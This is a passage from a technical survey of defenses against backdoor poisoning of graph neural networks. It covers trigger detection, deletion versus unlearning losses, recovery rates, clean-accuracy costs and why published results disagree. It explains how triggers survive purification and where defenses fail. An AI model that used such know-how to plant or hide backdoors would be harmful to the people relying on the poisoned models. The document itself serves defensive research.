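$$\mathbf{x}_i\leftarrow\alpha\,\mathbf{x}_i+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{m}_i.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much of the node's own features remain. Blending works against SPEAR because it weakens the trigger in the node's features. In the example above, $\alpha=0.5$ turns the altered victim (5, 1, 0) into (3, 0.9, 0.05). Averaging this with the neighbor then gives a score of −0.55, so the attack fails.

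Du and colleagues report an ASR between 0.17% and 0.70% for SPEAR on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and OGB-arxiv. These figures are hard to rely on for two reasons. Their method pretrains a GCN on a clean graph, which a defender normally lacks, although they state that no defense in their experiments had access to one. They also report finding 85% of SPEAR's poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, but with 565 poisoned nodes and a candidate list of 125, the method could find at most 22%, unless it draws up the list more than once.

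## Deleting, relabeling or unlearning the suspected nodes

A defender can delete the suspected nodes, relabel them, or keep them and train the model not to predict the target class for them, which the literature calls unlearning. Deletion works badly in experiments, although it seems the safest option because a model cannot learn a trigger it never sees.

### Why deletion is not enough

Zhang and colleagues tested deletion after a deliberately weak RIGBD run on OGB-arxiv, where DPGBA had poisoned 565 victims. The run found 17.4% of them, about 98. After they deleted these and trained an ordinary GNN on the rest, the ASR was about 80%, compared with 95.6% with no defense. The GNN still learned the association from the 467 remaining victims. UGBA reaches 96.6% ASR on this graph with only 160 victims.

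PRAETORIAN found over 90% of both victims and trigger nodes on average, but when Yang and colleagues deleted those nodes and retrained normally, the average ASR only fell from 85.0% to 66.1%. Missed nodes cannot explain all of the remaining ASR. In six of the 16 settings, PRAETORIAN found every victim and trigger node, so deletion left no poison in the training graph. If the ASR had dropped to zero in those six and stayed at its undefended level in the other ten, the average would have been about 50%. Some triggers must therefore have worked on models trained on graphs without any poison.

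Zhang and colleagues removed all of DPGBA's triggers from the training graph, trained a two-layer GCN, and attached triggers to the test nodes. The model assigned 34.7% of the triggered nodes to the target class on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 14.3% and 2.5% for random guessing. The rate without triggers may be lower than random guessing, because a trained model may rarely pick a given class. When Liu and colleagues removed the triggers from test nodes on Cora, between 0.9% and 5.8% of the nodes were assigned to the target class, depending on the attack. The triggers therefore probably caused most of the 34.7%.

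The attacker designs triggers on a surrogate model trained on the same data as the defender's model. DPGBA moves the embeddings of triggered nodes toward those of real target-class nodes, so its triggers end up resembling the neighbors of a target-class node. If the target class in Cora is theory, a trigger that looks like a theory paper makes the paper it attaches to look like one that cites theory, and a good classifier will respond to that. The model learned this response from clean nodes, so deleting the poisoned nodes does not remove it.

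### The unlearning loss

Unlearning uses the suspects as counterexamples. RIGBD trains a new classifier $f$, which can have any GNN architecture, by minimizing

$$\sum_{v\in L\setminus S}\ell\big(f(v),y_v\big)+\sum_{v\in S}\log p_v.$$

Here $S$ is the set of suspected victims, $L$ is the set of all labeled nodes, including the victims, and $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives the target class $y_t$ for node $v$. The first sum is the ordinary training loss. The second is the cross-entropy loss for the label $y_t$, $-\log p_v$, with its sign reversed. A suspect with $p_v = 0.88$ contributes −0.13 and one with $p_v = 0.01$ contributes −4.6, so the loss falls as the model loses confidence in $y_t$.

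The triggers stay attached to the suspected nodes during this training, so it penalizes the model for predicting $y_t$ when a trigger is present, which deletion does not do. Where triggers imitate the neighbors of the target class, Zhang and colleagues expect the penalty to make the model learn subtler differences between the triggers and real neighbors.

The reversed loss came from anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a 2021 defense for image classifiers that unlearns the examples a model fits fastest. Its results on graphs depend heavily on which nodes are suspected. In *MADE*, Lin, Li and Wang (2024) tested ABL against UGBA with a GCN. On Cora, the ASR fell only from 99.8% to 96.9%. On OGB-arxiv, it fell to zero, but clean accuracy also fell, from 59.2% to 35.8%.

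RIGBD's loss also has no lower limit. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the model's raw score for the target class is $1-p$, where $p$ is the target-class probability. That is 0.12 at $p=0.88$ and 0.99 at $p=0.01$, so the loss pushes hardest against the target class after the model has already unlearned it. MADE instead minimizes $p$, whose gradient is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.11 at $p=0.88$ and 0.01 at $p=0.01$, so the push is weak once the model has unlearned the target class.

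Lin and colleagues had reason to be careful, because they mainly studied graph classification, where each training example is a whole graph and datasets are small. On PROTEINS, which has 1,113 graphs, unlearning entire flagged graphs reduced accuracy by over 15% by the time the trigger stopped working. Most of a poisoned graph is clean, and the model unlearned the clean part too. Node classification has a milder version of the problem, because the model's input also includes a victim node's real neighbors when it unlearns that node's label.

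### Why a partial list can be enough

Deleting the 17.4% of victims that were detected left an ASR of about 80%, but unlearning the same nodes reduced it to 1.86%. This is surprising because the missed victims outnumbered the suspects by almost five to one. If the model gave every triggered node the same target-class probability $p$, the 98 suspects would add $98\log p$ to the loss and the 467 missed victims would add $-467\log p$. The total, $-369\log p$, is smallest at $p=1$, so minimizing the loss would preserve the backdoor.

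The model must therefore treat the two groups differently. Zhang and colleagues argue that RIGBD's ranking finds the victims with the most effective triggers first. The victims it misses have less influence on training, and unlearning also weakens their triggers because they resemble the detected ones.

Another possible reason is the size of the gradients. A missed victim pulls the target-class score up with a strength of $1-p$, which shrinks as the model fits its label, while a suspect pushes the score down with a strength that grows toward 1. The final classifier, unlike RIGBD's detection model, can use a node's own features, so it can fit some missed victims by memorizing them. If it gives the 467 missed victims an average target-class probability of 0.9, their combined pull is about 47, while the suspects' combined push can reach 98. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right,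 MADE's loss would be less effective with a short list of suspects, because its push fades.

Other tests show that a partial list does not always suffice:

| Test | Victims found | ASR after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| RIGBD, DPGBA on OGB-arxiv (Zhang and colleagues) | 17.4% | 1.9% |
| RIGBD, UGBA on Cora (Liu and colleagues) | 10% | 3.1% |
| RIGBD, UGBA on Physics (Liu and colleagues) | 12.5% | 100% |
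| PRAETORIAN with one score, GTA on PubMed (Yang and colleagues) | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| PRAETORIAN with one score, UGBA on PubMed (Yang and colleagues) | 19% | 54.4% |

In the Physics test, nine in ten flagged nodes were clean, so few of the counterexamples carried a trigger. The 54.4% on PubMed is an average over five runs. Detection precision there was exactly 60%, which suggests that PRAETORIAN flagged nothing in two runs and only victims in the other three. If so, the ASR in those three was about 30%, which is close to chance for a graph with three classes.

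### Unlearning the trigger nodes as well

PRAETORIAN, unlike RIGBD, also has a list of trigger nodes to unlearn on, and it minimizes

$$\sum_{v_i\in\mathcal{V}_F}\ell\big(f(\mathcal{G}_F,v_i),y_i\big)-\sum_{c}\sum_{v_i\in\mathcal{S}_c}\ell\big(f(\mathcal{G}_T,v_i),c\big).$$

Here, $\mathcal{G}_T$ is the poisoned graph, $\mathcal{G}_F$ is the same graph without the suspected nodes, and $\mathcal{V}_F$ is the node set of $\mathcal{G}_F$. $\mathcal{S}_c$ contains the victims and trigger nodes that PRAETORIAN associates with the suspected target class $c$. The model learns ordinary classification on the graph without suspected triggers, and unlearns on the graph where they are still attached. Unlearning doesn't require labels for the trigger nodes, because the victims' labels reveal $c$. With three-node triggers, each victim and its trigger can provide four counterexamples, compared with one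 from the victim alone.

Yang and colleagues found that unlearning only on victims worked better than deletion but worse than the full method. They conclude that victims alone do not cover everything the attacker injected. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, RIGBD brought the attack success rate close to zero by unlearning only on victims, so unlearning does not always need the trigger nodes. The trigger nodes probably matter most when the list of victims is short.

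Unlearning is riskier when the attacker chooses victims that already belong to the target class. Their labels are correct, so the unlearning loss penalizes correct predictions. Against one such attack on Cora, a one-node version of DPGBA with 40 or 80 victims, PRAETORIAN lowered clean accuracy by two to three points.

In Pan and colleagues' published algorithm, CoGBD cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes before it unlearns on suspected victims. If it has found every trigger node, the victims no longer carry triggers, so unlearning on them cannot train the model to ignore triggers. In that case, CoGBD works much like deletion against attacks that add nodes. This was enough to defend against UGBA on OGB-arxiv, where CoGBD found every trigger node. SPEAR has no trigger edges to cut, so unlearning has its full effect against it.

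### Weighting by suspicion

CoGBD needs a gentler form of unlearning than RIGBD because most of the nodes it flags are clean. It lowers the model's confidence in each suspect's label without identifying a target class, so each clean labeled node it flags trains the model against a correct label.

One safeguard is an overall weight $\lambda$ on the unlearning term. As Pan and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 on OGB-arxiv, both the ASR and clean accuracy fell, and they recommend 0.1 in most cases. RIGBD's loss corresponds to a weight of 1. The other safeguard is a suspicion score for each node,

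$$s_i=\sigma\left(\frac{e_i-\mu_e}{\tau\,\sigma_e}\right),$$

where $e_i$ is the node's reconstruction error, $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, $\tau$ controls how sharply the score rises, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. CoGBD multiplies the ordinary loss of an unflagged labeled node by $(1-s_i)^a$ and the unlearning loss of a suspect by $s_i^b$, with fixed exponents $a$ and $b$. A borderline suspect therefore counts for less than an extreme one, and a victim that escaped the list has less influence if its error is fairly high.

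Pan and colleagues removed these weights on OGB-arxiv to measure their effect:

| Attack | Accuracy, with weights | Accuracy, without | ASR, with weights | ASR, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 65.1% | 60.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| UGBA | 65.4% | 63.6% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| DPGBA | 66.0% | 63.4% | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| SPEAR | 67.2% | 63.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The weights mainly protect accuracy. Only DPGBA's ASR changed by more than a point.

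The formula above follows Pan and colleagues' explanation that a larger $s_i$ marks a more unusual node. Their printed formula has a minus sign in front of the fraction, which reverses this. With $\tau=1$, a node two standard deviations above the mean scores 0.88 under the formula above but 0.12 under the printed one. The printed formula would barely unlearn the most suspicious nodes and would give the most weight to the labels of missed victims. However, their introduction also describes weights that fall as the error rises, so the mistake could be in the formula or in the explanation. The accuracy gains don't show which is right, because nearly switching off unlearning would also protect the clean nodes. It is worth checking the sign in the latest version of the paper before reimplementing CoGBD.

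### Where unlearned nodes end up

Unlearning trains the model not to predict the attacker's target class for a triggered node, but doesn't train it to predict the correct class. Liu and colleagues object that this turns a targeted attack into an untargeted one, because the node is still misclassified even though the attacker no longer chooses the class. Neither ASR nor clean accuracy measures these errors, since ASR counts any class other than the target as a success for the defender and clean accuracy covers only nodes without triggers.

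They propose the defense recovery rate (DRR), the share of triggered test nodes to which the defended model gives the same class as before the attack:

$$\text{DRR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}_t|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}_t}\mathbb{1}\big[f_p(v)=f_c(v)\big].$$

$\mathcal{V}_t$ is the set of triggered test nodes, $f_c(v)$ is the prediction before the attack and $f_p(v)$ is the prediction after attack and defense. (The formula in their appendix instead counts a node as recovered whenever neither prediction is the target class. Any model that never predicts the target class would then score very high, which does not fit their text or their results.)

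Liu and colleagues also derive the recovery rate to expect from unlearning. Let $K$ be the number of classes and $\rho$ the share of nodes that the model assigned to the target class before the attack. An unlearned model avoids the target class on triggered nodes, so the share $\rho$ never recovers. If the model scatters the others evenly over the remaining $K-1$ classes, each returns to its earlier class with probability $1/(K-1)$. The expected rate is

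$$\mathbb{E}[\text{DRR}]=\frac{1-\rho}{K-1}.$$

Cora has seven classes. With GTA's triggers removed, 5.8% of the test nodes were classified as the target class, so $\rho$ is about 0.058 and the formula gives a recovery rate of $0.942/6$, or about 16%. Liu and colleagues measured the actual rate by giving RIGBD's unlearning stage a perfect list of victims. It recovered 15.9% of the nodes, with an ASR of zero.

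The match is less impressive across the other datasets. The formula column here assumes $\rho=0$, which gives the highest rate the formula allows.

| Dataset | Classes | Formula | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 16.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 24.7% |
| Citeseer | 6 | 20.0% | 20.7% | 19.5% | 21.3% |
| PubMed | 3 | 50.0% | 40.7% | 79.5% | 32.6% |
| Physics | 5 | 25.0% | 15.7% | 51.0% | 10.4% |
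| Flickr | 7 | 16.7% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 9.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 2.6% | 36.5% | 2.2% | 48.6% |

(Liu and colleagues list three classes for Citeseer, but the dataset has six.)

The proof's weak point is its assumption of even scattering, which conflicts with one of its own steps. Unlearning raises the score of each other class in proportion to its current probability, so the class in second place gains most. Suppose a victim has probabilities of 0.88 for the target class, 0.08 for its true class and 0.04 for a third. The true class gains twice as fast as the third and will probably become the prediction. The true class is likely to be in second place when the real neighbors still have some influence, as they may on OGB-arxiv. When the trigger outweighs them, the class in second place may be the same for every victim, and recovery then depends on how common that class is. Flickr's high rates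 under GTA and UGBA fit this, because a weak classifier there assigns most nodes to one class.

The objection matters most when there are many classes and predicting the exact one is important. With two classes, as in a detector of malicious accounts, the formula gives $1-\rho$, because a node moved out of one class can only go to the other. But if the model has learned that a trigger means "not normal", an attacker can now attach triggers to an honest user's account to have it flagged as malicious.

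Relabeling could answer the objection. When a round of random edge dropping removes a victim's trigger, RIGBD's model usually predicts the victim's true class. A defender could relabel the victim with the most common non-target prediction from those rounds and train on it with the trigger still attached, so that the model learns to predict the true class even when the trigger is present. RIGBD, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD do not do this. The method would fail against SPEAR, because dropping edges leaves its trigger in place. On Flickr, classifiers are right less than half the time, so many of the new labels would be wrong.

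### Deleting triggers at prediction

Removing the trigger from the new graph before classifying its nodes restores the original neighborhood, so the model can make its original prediction. SimGuard does this with its trained detector, and its recovery rate was at least 95% in all 24 combinations of attack and dataset. Against GTA on Cora, it recovered every node, while unlearning with a perfect list recovered 15.9%.

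The result depends on how accurately the defender can identify triggers. Liu and colleagues also applied Prune at prediction time. Against GTA on Cora, it found 98.9% of the trigger nodes, but only about 14% of what it flagged was part of a trigger, and the recovery rate was 85.6%. Cutting clean edges probably caused much of the shortfall. Against UGBA, it found almost no triggers, and the recovery rate was 17.3%.

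Deleting suspected nodes at prediction time works better when the trigger consists of added nodes, a detector can reliably separate them from real ones, and the defender needs the target node's actual class. It also suits triggers that work on clean-trained models, because it removes the trigger instead of training the model to resist it. Unlearning works better when the trigger is in the target node's own features or consists of added nodes that look real. It also adds no work at prediction time.

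MADE gives each edge a weight, or mask, that reduces messages from suspected triggers, both in training and when predicting on new graphs. In its node-classification tests against UGBA, a GCN with MADE had an ASR of 5.7% on PubMed and zero on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. But accuracy on PubMed fell from 81.9% without a defense to 71.7%.

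## What purification costs in clean accuracy

OGB-arxiv has 1,166,243 edges, so a 10% cut removes about 116,600 of them. An attacker with 160 victims and three-node triggers adds at most 640 edges, three inside each trigger and one connecting it to its victim. Even if Prune removed every trigger edge first, over 99% of the edges it cut would be real citations. This also holds for the training graph, which has 80% of the nodes and therefore only about 64% of the edges. With 565 victims and three connecting edges per trigger, the share of real citations there would still be above 95%.

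If the ranking were perfect, cutting less than 0.1% of the training edges would remove all 640. The defender cuts a hundred times more because the ranking is imperfect and the defender doesn't know how many triggers there are.

Liu and colleagues found that, against SBA and GTA, Prune caught at least 90% of the trigger nodes in the training graph on all six datasets. However, its precision, the share of what it flagged that belonged to a trigger, was between 0.11% on Flickr and 0.86% on Cora. On the unseen graph, where the attacker triggers half of the nodes, precision rose to between 9% and 27%.

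### The cost on unpoisoned graphs

Dai and colleagues ran Prune on unattacked graphs, and Zhang and Dai did the same with OD at its 3% cut. Both groups averaged clean accuracy over three GNN architectures.

| Dataset | No defense (2023 test) | Prune | No defense (2024 test) | OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.1% | 79.7% | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| PubMed | 84.9% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.0% |
| Flickr | 46.4% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 46.2% |
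| OGB-arxiv | 65.5% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 65.8% |

Prune lowered accuracy by more than three points on three of the four datasets and had no effect on PubMed. Dai and colleagues nevertheless call Prune's effect on accuracy negligible, based on results from poisoned graphs, where it lowered accuracy on OGB-arxiv by only about one point.

Prune alone may reduce accuracy on Cora less than the published 79.7% implies. On unpoisoned graphs, the published accuracies for Prune and Prune+LD are identical to two decimals on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, although Prune+LD also discards labels, which should change the results. On poisoned Cora graphs, Prune reached about 83% and Prune+LD about 80%, so the 79.7% looks like a result for Prune+LD.

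Discarding labels hurts clean accuracy on Cora because the graph has few of them. If edges were deleted at random, removing 10% of them would affect about 29% of Cora's training nodes, and the labeled ones among them would lose their labels. The same calculation gives 69% for OGB-arxiv, where nodes have more neighbors. The real shares are probably lower, since edges between dissimilar nodes tend to cluster around the same nodes. But OGB-arxiv has about 17,000 labels, and discarding some of them changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

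OD appears to reduce clean accuracy very little, but the test may not capture the full loss. OD also deletes suspicious nodes from the unseen graph, and a deleted node gets no prediction, which on a real platform would leave a user without an answer. If 3% of Cora's test nodes were deleted and counted as errors, accuracy would fall by up to 2.5 points. It fell by 0.1 points, so the deleted nodes were either left out of the average or given a prediction in some other way.

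### GNNGuard and randomized smoothing

Zhang and colleagues compared more defenses on graphs poisoned by DPGBA, using a GCN and five runs. The table gives clean accuracy.

| Dataset | No defense | Prune | OD | GNNGuard | Smoothing | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3% | 85.3% | 83.6% | 78.5% | 69.6% | 85.2% |
| Citeseer | 74.1% | 73.2% | 73.7% | 60.8% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| PubMed | 85.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 80.8% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
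| Physics | 95.6% | 94.7% | 95.5% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Flickr | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.6% | 43.5% | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 65.7% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 58.4% | 65.2% |

Prune's two-point gain on Cora is about five test nodes, so it could be chance. GNNGuard lost accuracy on every dataset, and more than 13 points on Citeseer. Its effect on accuracy varies across papers, though. Liu and colleagues found that GNNGuard raised accuracy on Flickr from 45.8% to 50.3% under SBA, perhaps because neighbors there are a poor guide to a node's class and giving them less weight helps.

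Randomized smoothing reduced clean accuracy the most, by 13.7 points on Cora and 7.3 on OGB-arxiv. Raising the drop rate to 0.8 lowered it further, to 66.3% on Cora and 54.5% on OGB-arxiv.

PubMed is again the exception. At a drop rate of 0.8, smoothing kept an accuracy of 85.7%, and DPGBA's ASR fell to 27.1%, below the 33% that random guessing would give. The model apparently classifies PubMed's papers almost as well from their own features as from their neighborhoods. A defender can discard most edges of such a graph with little loss of accuracy, so PubMed is a poor guide to how much edge removal would reduce accuracy on other graphs.

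### When only the training graph is clean

Two later papers report a much larger loss when OD is used against GTA on OGB-arxiv. Liu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 44.4%, compared with 60.6% for the undefended model, and Yang and colleagues measured 38.9%, compared with 62.7%. Zhang and Dai had found 64.9% for the same combination of defense and attack.

The likely cause is the stage at which each team applied the defense:

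| Method | Test | Graphs cleaned | Clean accuracy under GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OD | Zhang and Dai | Training and unseen | 64.9% |
| OD | Liu and colleagues | Training only | 44.4% |
| OD | Yang and colleagues | Training only | 38.9% |
| Prune | Liu and colleagues | Training and unseen | 63.9% |
| Prune | Yang and colleagues | Training only | 38.5% |

The unseen graph mixes clean and triggered nodes. In a two-layer GNN, a trigger reaches its victim in the first layer and the victim's neighbors in the second. If the attacker triggers half of the nodes, a clean node with two neighbors has a 75% chance of having at least one triggered neighbor. GTA's trigger features have extreme values that are absent from the cleaned training graph, so the model can misclassify the nodes they reach into any class.

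Another result from Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. In their OD run, GTA's ASR was only 0.35%, so the model no longer linked the trigger to the target class. But the trigger still changed almost all the predictions, and only 0.39% of the triggered nodes kept the class they had before the attack.

If this explanation is right, cleaning the unseen graph can also raise clean accuracy. Against GTA on Cora, Liu and colleagues measured 75.2% for the undefended model and 84.4% for SimGuard, which deletes triggers before the model makes its predictions.

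The collapse also distorts the averages. Across Yang and colleagues' 16 settings, mean accuracy was 67.9% without a defense, 65.4% with OD, and 65.3% with Prune. One setting, GTA on OGB-arxiv, accounts for about 60% of each method's average loss. Without that setting, the average loss is 1.0 point for OD and 1.2 for Prune.

### Which nodes lose the most

A similarity cutoff that prunes 10% of a graph's edges can remove all of one node's edges and none of another's. Suppose that two papers in OGB-arxiv have ten neighbors each. The first has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to all of its neighbors, and the second has 0.75. A cutoff of 0.8 keeps every edge of the first paper and removes every edge of the second. The second paper might apply one field's methods to another field's problem, so its links are unusual but informative.

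Nodes with few neighbors are also vulnerable, because each neighbor they lose takes away a larger share of their evidence. If neighbors were independent samples, the random error of their average would be inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Going from 14 neighbors to 13 would raise that error by 4%, and going from two to one would raise it by 41%.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much predictions for such nodes depend on individual edges. They poisoned nine graphs with UGBA and computed RIGBD's score over ten rounds, deleting half of the edges in each. The average scores on five of the graphs were:

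| Dataset | Victims | Clean, 1 neighbor | Clean, 2 neighbors | Clean, 3 neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 12.70 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Flickr | 2.56 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Texas | 4.10 | 0.65 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Cornell | 5.16 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Wisconsin | 6.08 | 0.64 | 1.94 | 1.48 |

RIGBD restores a node's original neighbors whenever a round deletes all of them. A node with one neighbor therefore never loses it, which probably explains why such nodes shift less than nodes with two. Prune has no such safeguard, so it can leave a node with no neighbors.

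### Graphs without homophily

Wisconsin, Cornell and Texas are small graphs of university web pages, where linked pages usually belong to different classes. Compared with Cora, clean nodes with two or three neighbors shift two to three times as much on these graphs, and victims shift less than half as much. On Cora, victims score 19 times as high as clean nodes with two neighbors, but on Texas they score less than three times as high.

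Zhang and colleagues tested RIGBD against DPGBA on the Wisconsin, Cornell and Texas graphs with 20 victims. RIGBD reduced the attack success rate from 93–100% to below 4%. Clean accuracy stayed at 48% on Wisconsin, rose from 50.0% to 53.5% on Cornell and fell from 44.4% to 42.9% on Texas.

These accuracy figures are very imprecise because the graphs have only 183 to 251 nodes. A clean test set of 10% has about 18 to 25 nodes, so one prediction changes accuracy by four to six points. The poisoning was also far heavier than usual. On Cornell, 20 victims and their 60 trigger nodes make up almost 40% of the poisoned training graph.

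The test did not include Prune, OD or GNNGuard, so it did not measure how much similarity filters reduce clean accuracy on these graphs. Prune's effect would depend on how the defender sets the cutoff. If similarity doesn't indicate which edges matter, a 10% quota deletes a roughly random tenth of the edges. A fixed cutoff from another dataset could delete nearly all of them.

The closest available measurement comes from Flickr, which Zhang and colleagues also class as a graph without homophily. In the 2023 test, Prune lowered accuracy on Flickr by 3.4 points, and by 4.8 points for GAT. Accuracy started at 46%, so a loss of 3.4 points is 7% of correct predictions, compared with 4% on Cora. But Pan and Chen measured higher feature-based homophily on Flickr than on Cora, so Flickr's neighbors are not especially dissimilar in their features, and it is a weak stand-in for a graph where Prune's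 assumption fails completely.

### Why random dropping can help accuracy

Deleting edges does not always reduce accuracy. In 2020, Rong, Huang and colleagues introduced DropEdge, a method that deletes a new random set of edges in every round of training. They found that it improved accuracy on several citation graphs, especially for deep networks.

DropEdge affects accuracy differently from Prune because it removes no edge permanently. With a 10% drop rate and 200 rounds of training, each edge is present in about 180 rounds. The model trains on many versions of each neighborhood, so it learns not to rely on any single neighbor, and it uses the complete graph at prediction. Random deletion also spreads the lost edges over all nodes, whereas Prune always removes the same edges from the same unusual nodes.

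Smoothing also drops edges at random, but at prediction time and at much higher rates. Its accuracy losses on Cora and OGB-arxiv suggest that the harm comes mainly from predicting with too few neighbors.

DropEdge does not defend against backdoors because, at a 10% drop rate, a trigger edge remains in 90% of training rounds, which is enough for the model to learn it.

### Choosing a threshold without knowing about an attack

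Prune always removes 10% and OD always removes 3%, so they lower clean accuracy just as much when nobody has attacked the graph. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how many nodes an attacker would trigger, and the standard tests exaggerate this number by triggering half the nodes in the unseen graph.

On a platform with one million accounts, Prune would add 33,000 wrong predictions if it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, as it did in the 2023 test on OGB-arxiv. An attacker who triggers 500 accounts with an ASR of 95% would cause about 475. Even if an attack is certain and Prune stops it completely, Prune is worth using only if each error the attacker causes does at least about 70 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If the chance of an attack is one in ten, the ratio rises to about 700. The tradeoff may be acceptable in fraud detection, where attackers choose their most valuable accounts,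 but probably not in a system that recommends articles.

A defender can measure how much accuracy a threshold loses on held-out labeled nodes, but can't measure how much it lowers ASR without the attacker's triggers. A defender can reasonably try several thresholds, from mild to severe, and keep the most severe one that does not noticeably lower accuracy. On OGB-arxiv, a validation set of about 17,000 nodes has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points, which is precise enough. Cora's has about 270 nodes and an error of about 2.3 points, so a loss of one or two points can go unnoticed. Comparing predictions with and without purification node by node reduces this error, because most of the predictions will be the same.

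A lower cutoff may also stop the attacks that Prune can stop. GTA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv have an average feature-based homophily of −0.10, far below the cutoff of 0.8 that Prune uses on that dataset. A cutoff of 0.5 would probably catch most of GTA's trigger edges and remove far fewer citations. UGBA's triggers pass both cutoffs. Published tests have not compared cutoffs in this way.

The alternative is a rule that flags almost nothing on a clean graph. RIGBD takes the label of the highest-ranked node as the target class and stops at the first two consecutive nodes with other labels. If a clean graph's classes are equal in size and its nodes are ranked in random order, this rule flags an average of about 1.1 nodes when there are 40 classes and 2.8 when there are three. Zhang and colleagues trained RIGBD on six unpoisoned graphs, and its accuracy was 0.1 to 0.6 points lower than a GCN's.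 PRAETORIAN flags nothing unless the scores form two separate groups, so it also misses attacks whose victims score like clean nodes.

### What average accuracy hides

A three-point drop in clean accuracy can mean that accuracy falls slightly for every kind of node or sharply for a few kinds. If 10% of nodes have one or two neighbors, and their accuracy falls from 60% to 30% while nothing else changes, the average falls by three points. On OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes, a model that stopped recognizing a class with 0.5% of the nodes would lose at most half a point.

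The change in average accuracy is also only the difference between new errors and new correct answers. Liu and colleagues' recovery rate, the share of triggered nodes that return to their earlier class, captures more of the change. Against SBA on OGB-arxiv, Prune found every trigger node in both graphs, but clean accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.8% and only 83.3% of the triggered nodes returned to their earlier class. SimGuard reached 97.9% in the same setting, so retraining alone explains little of the gap, and most of it probably comes from the clean edges that Prune removed.

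If clean nodes change predicted class as often as triggered ones, about 17 in 100, then a net loss of 3.3 correct answers per 100 nodes means that between 3 and 10 nodes went from right to wrong and up to 7 went from wrong to right. The corrections don't help users whose nodes are newly misclassified. A defender can count both kinds of change by comparing the two models' answers on any labeled validation set, and break them down by class and number of neighbors.

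## Testing a defense and reading conflicting published results

Four teams have tested Prune, OD and RIGBD against the same attacks on the same datasets, and some of their results are nearly opposite. The teams introduced RIGBD (Zhang and colleagues), CoGBD (Pan and Chen), SimGuard (Liu and colleagues) and PRAETORIAN (Yang and colleagues). The table gives the ASR for three of the widest disagreements.

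| Defense, attack and dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and Chen | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGBD, DPGBA, PubMed | 0.03% | 1.61% | 0% | 95.88% |
| Prune, DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 90.47% | 0.16% | 10.67% | 90.86% |
| OD, GTA, Cora | 0.04% | 59.56% | 100% | 98.49% |

Without a defense, every team measured an ASR between 92% and 100% in these settings, so the attacks were about equally strong. The results diverged only with a defense in place. The highest ASR against RIGBD was 0.34% in the main tests of the paper that introduced it, while the average was 55.4% in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Each team had more reason to get its own method working well than its rivals'.

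No single cause explains all three rows. The teams' settings and their other results make some causes much more likely than others.

### Cleaning one graph or both

A defender who cleans only the training graph leaves the triggers attached to the test nodes. Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both ran OD this way, unlike Zhang and Dai. The ASRs for OD against GTA show how much this matters:

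| Dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and Chen | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.04% | 59.6% | 100% | 98.5% |
| PubMed | 0.03% | 40.0% | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Flickr | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0% | 0.35% | 0% |

The two teams that cleaned only the training graph got results within three points of each other on every dataset. They worked separately and used different numbers of victims on OGB-arxiv, so the best explanation for the high values on Cora and PubMed is that both cleaned only at the training stage.

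Liu and colleagues also found that OD flagged every GTA trigger node connected to a victim in Cora's training graph, yet the ASR stayed at 100%. Since the model had no triggers to learn from, GTA's triggers on Cora apparently work even on models trained without them, as some of DPGBA's do. The same is probably true on PubMed.

Triggers in the unseen graph also harm clean nodes. Yang and colleagues trained a model on a clean graph and tested it on a graph that contained triggers from their strongest version of DPGBA. Accuracy on the clean nodes was 66.15%, compared with about 83% for a model trained and tested without triggers. Because the training graph was already clean, purifying it could not have prevented this loss.

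The near-zero figures from Zhang and colleagues fit a defense that cleans both graphs, as OD originally did. Pan and Chen's figures are harder to interpret. If the attack succeeded completely in two of five runs and failed completely in the other three, the average would be exactly the 40.0% they report, and three successes would give close to their 59.6% on Cora. OD may therefore have caught the triggers in some runs and missed them in others. Such mixed results are plausible on Cora, where the 3% cut is too small to remove all the trigger nodes of 40 victims.

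The stage at which Prune is applied also explains part of the disagreement over how well it defends against DPGBA. Liu and colleagues applied Prune to both the training graph and the unseen graph on OGB-arxiv, and the ASR fell from 92.6% to 10.7%. Prune detected all of the connecting trigger nodes in the unseen graph but none in the training graph, so pruning only the training graph would have achieved nothing in that run. Yang and colleagues pruned only the training graph, and their ASR stayed at 90.9%.

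### The number of victims

Zhang and colleagues and Pan and Chen used the larger victim budgets, while Yang and colleagues used the smaller ones on Cora and PubMed. Liu and colleagues took each attack's settings from its original paper, which for UGBA means the smaller budgets. RIGBD's results against UGBA largely divide by budget size. The number of victims is in parentheses.

| Dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and Chen | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
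|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.01% (40) | 13.2% (40) | 3.1% (10) | 92.5% (10) |
| PubMed | 0.01% (160) | 11.8% (160) | 97.0% (40) | 95.5% (40) |
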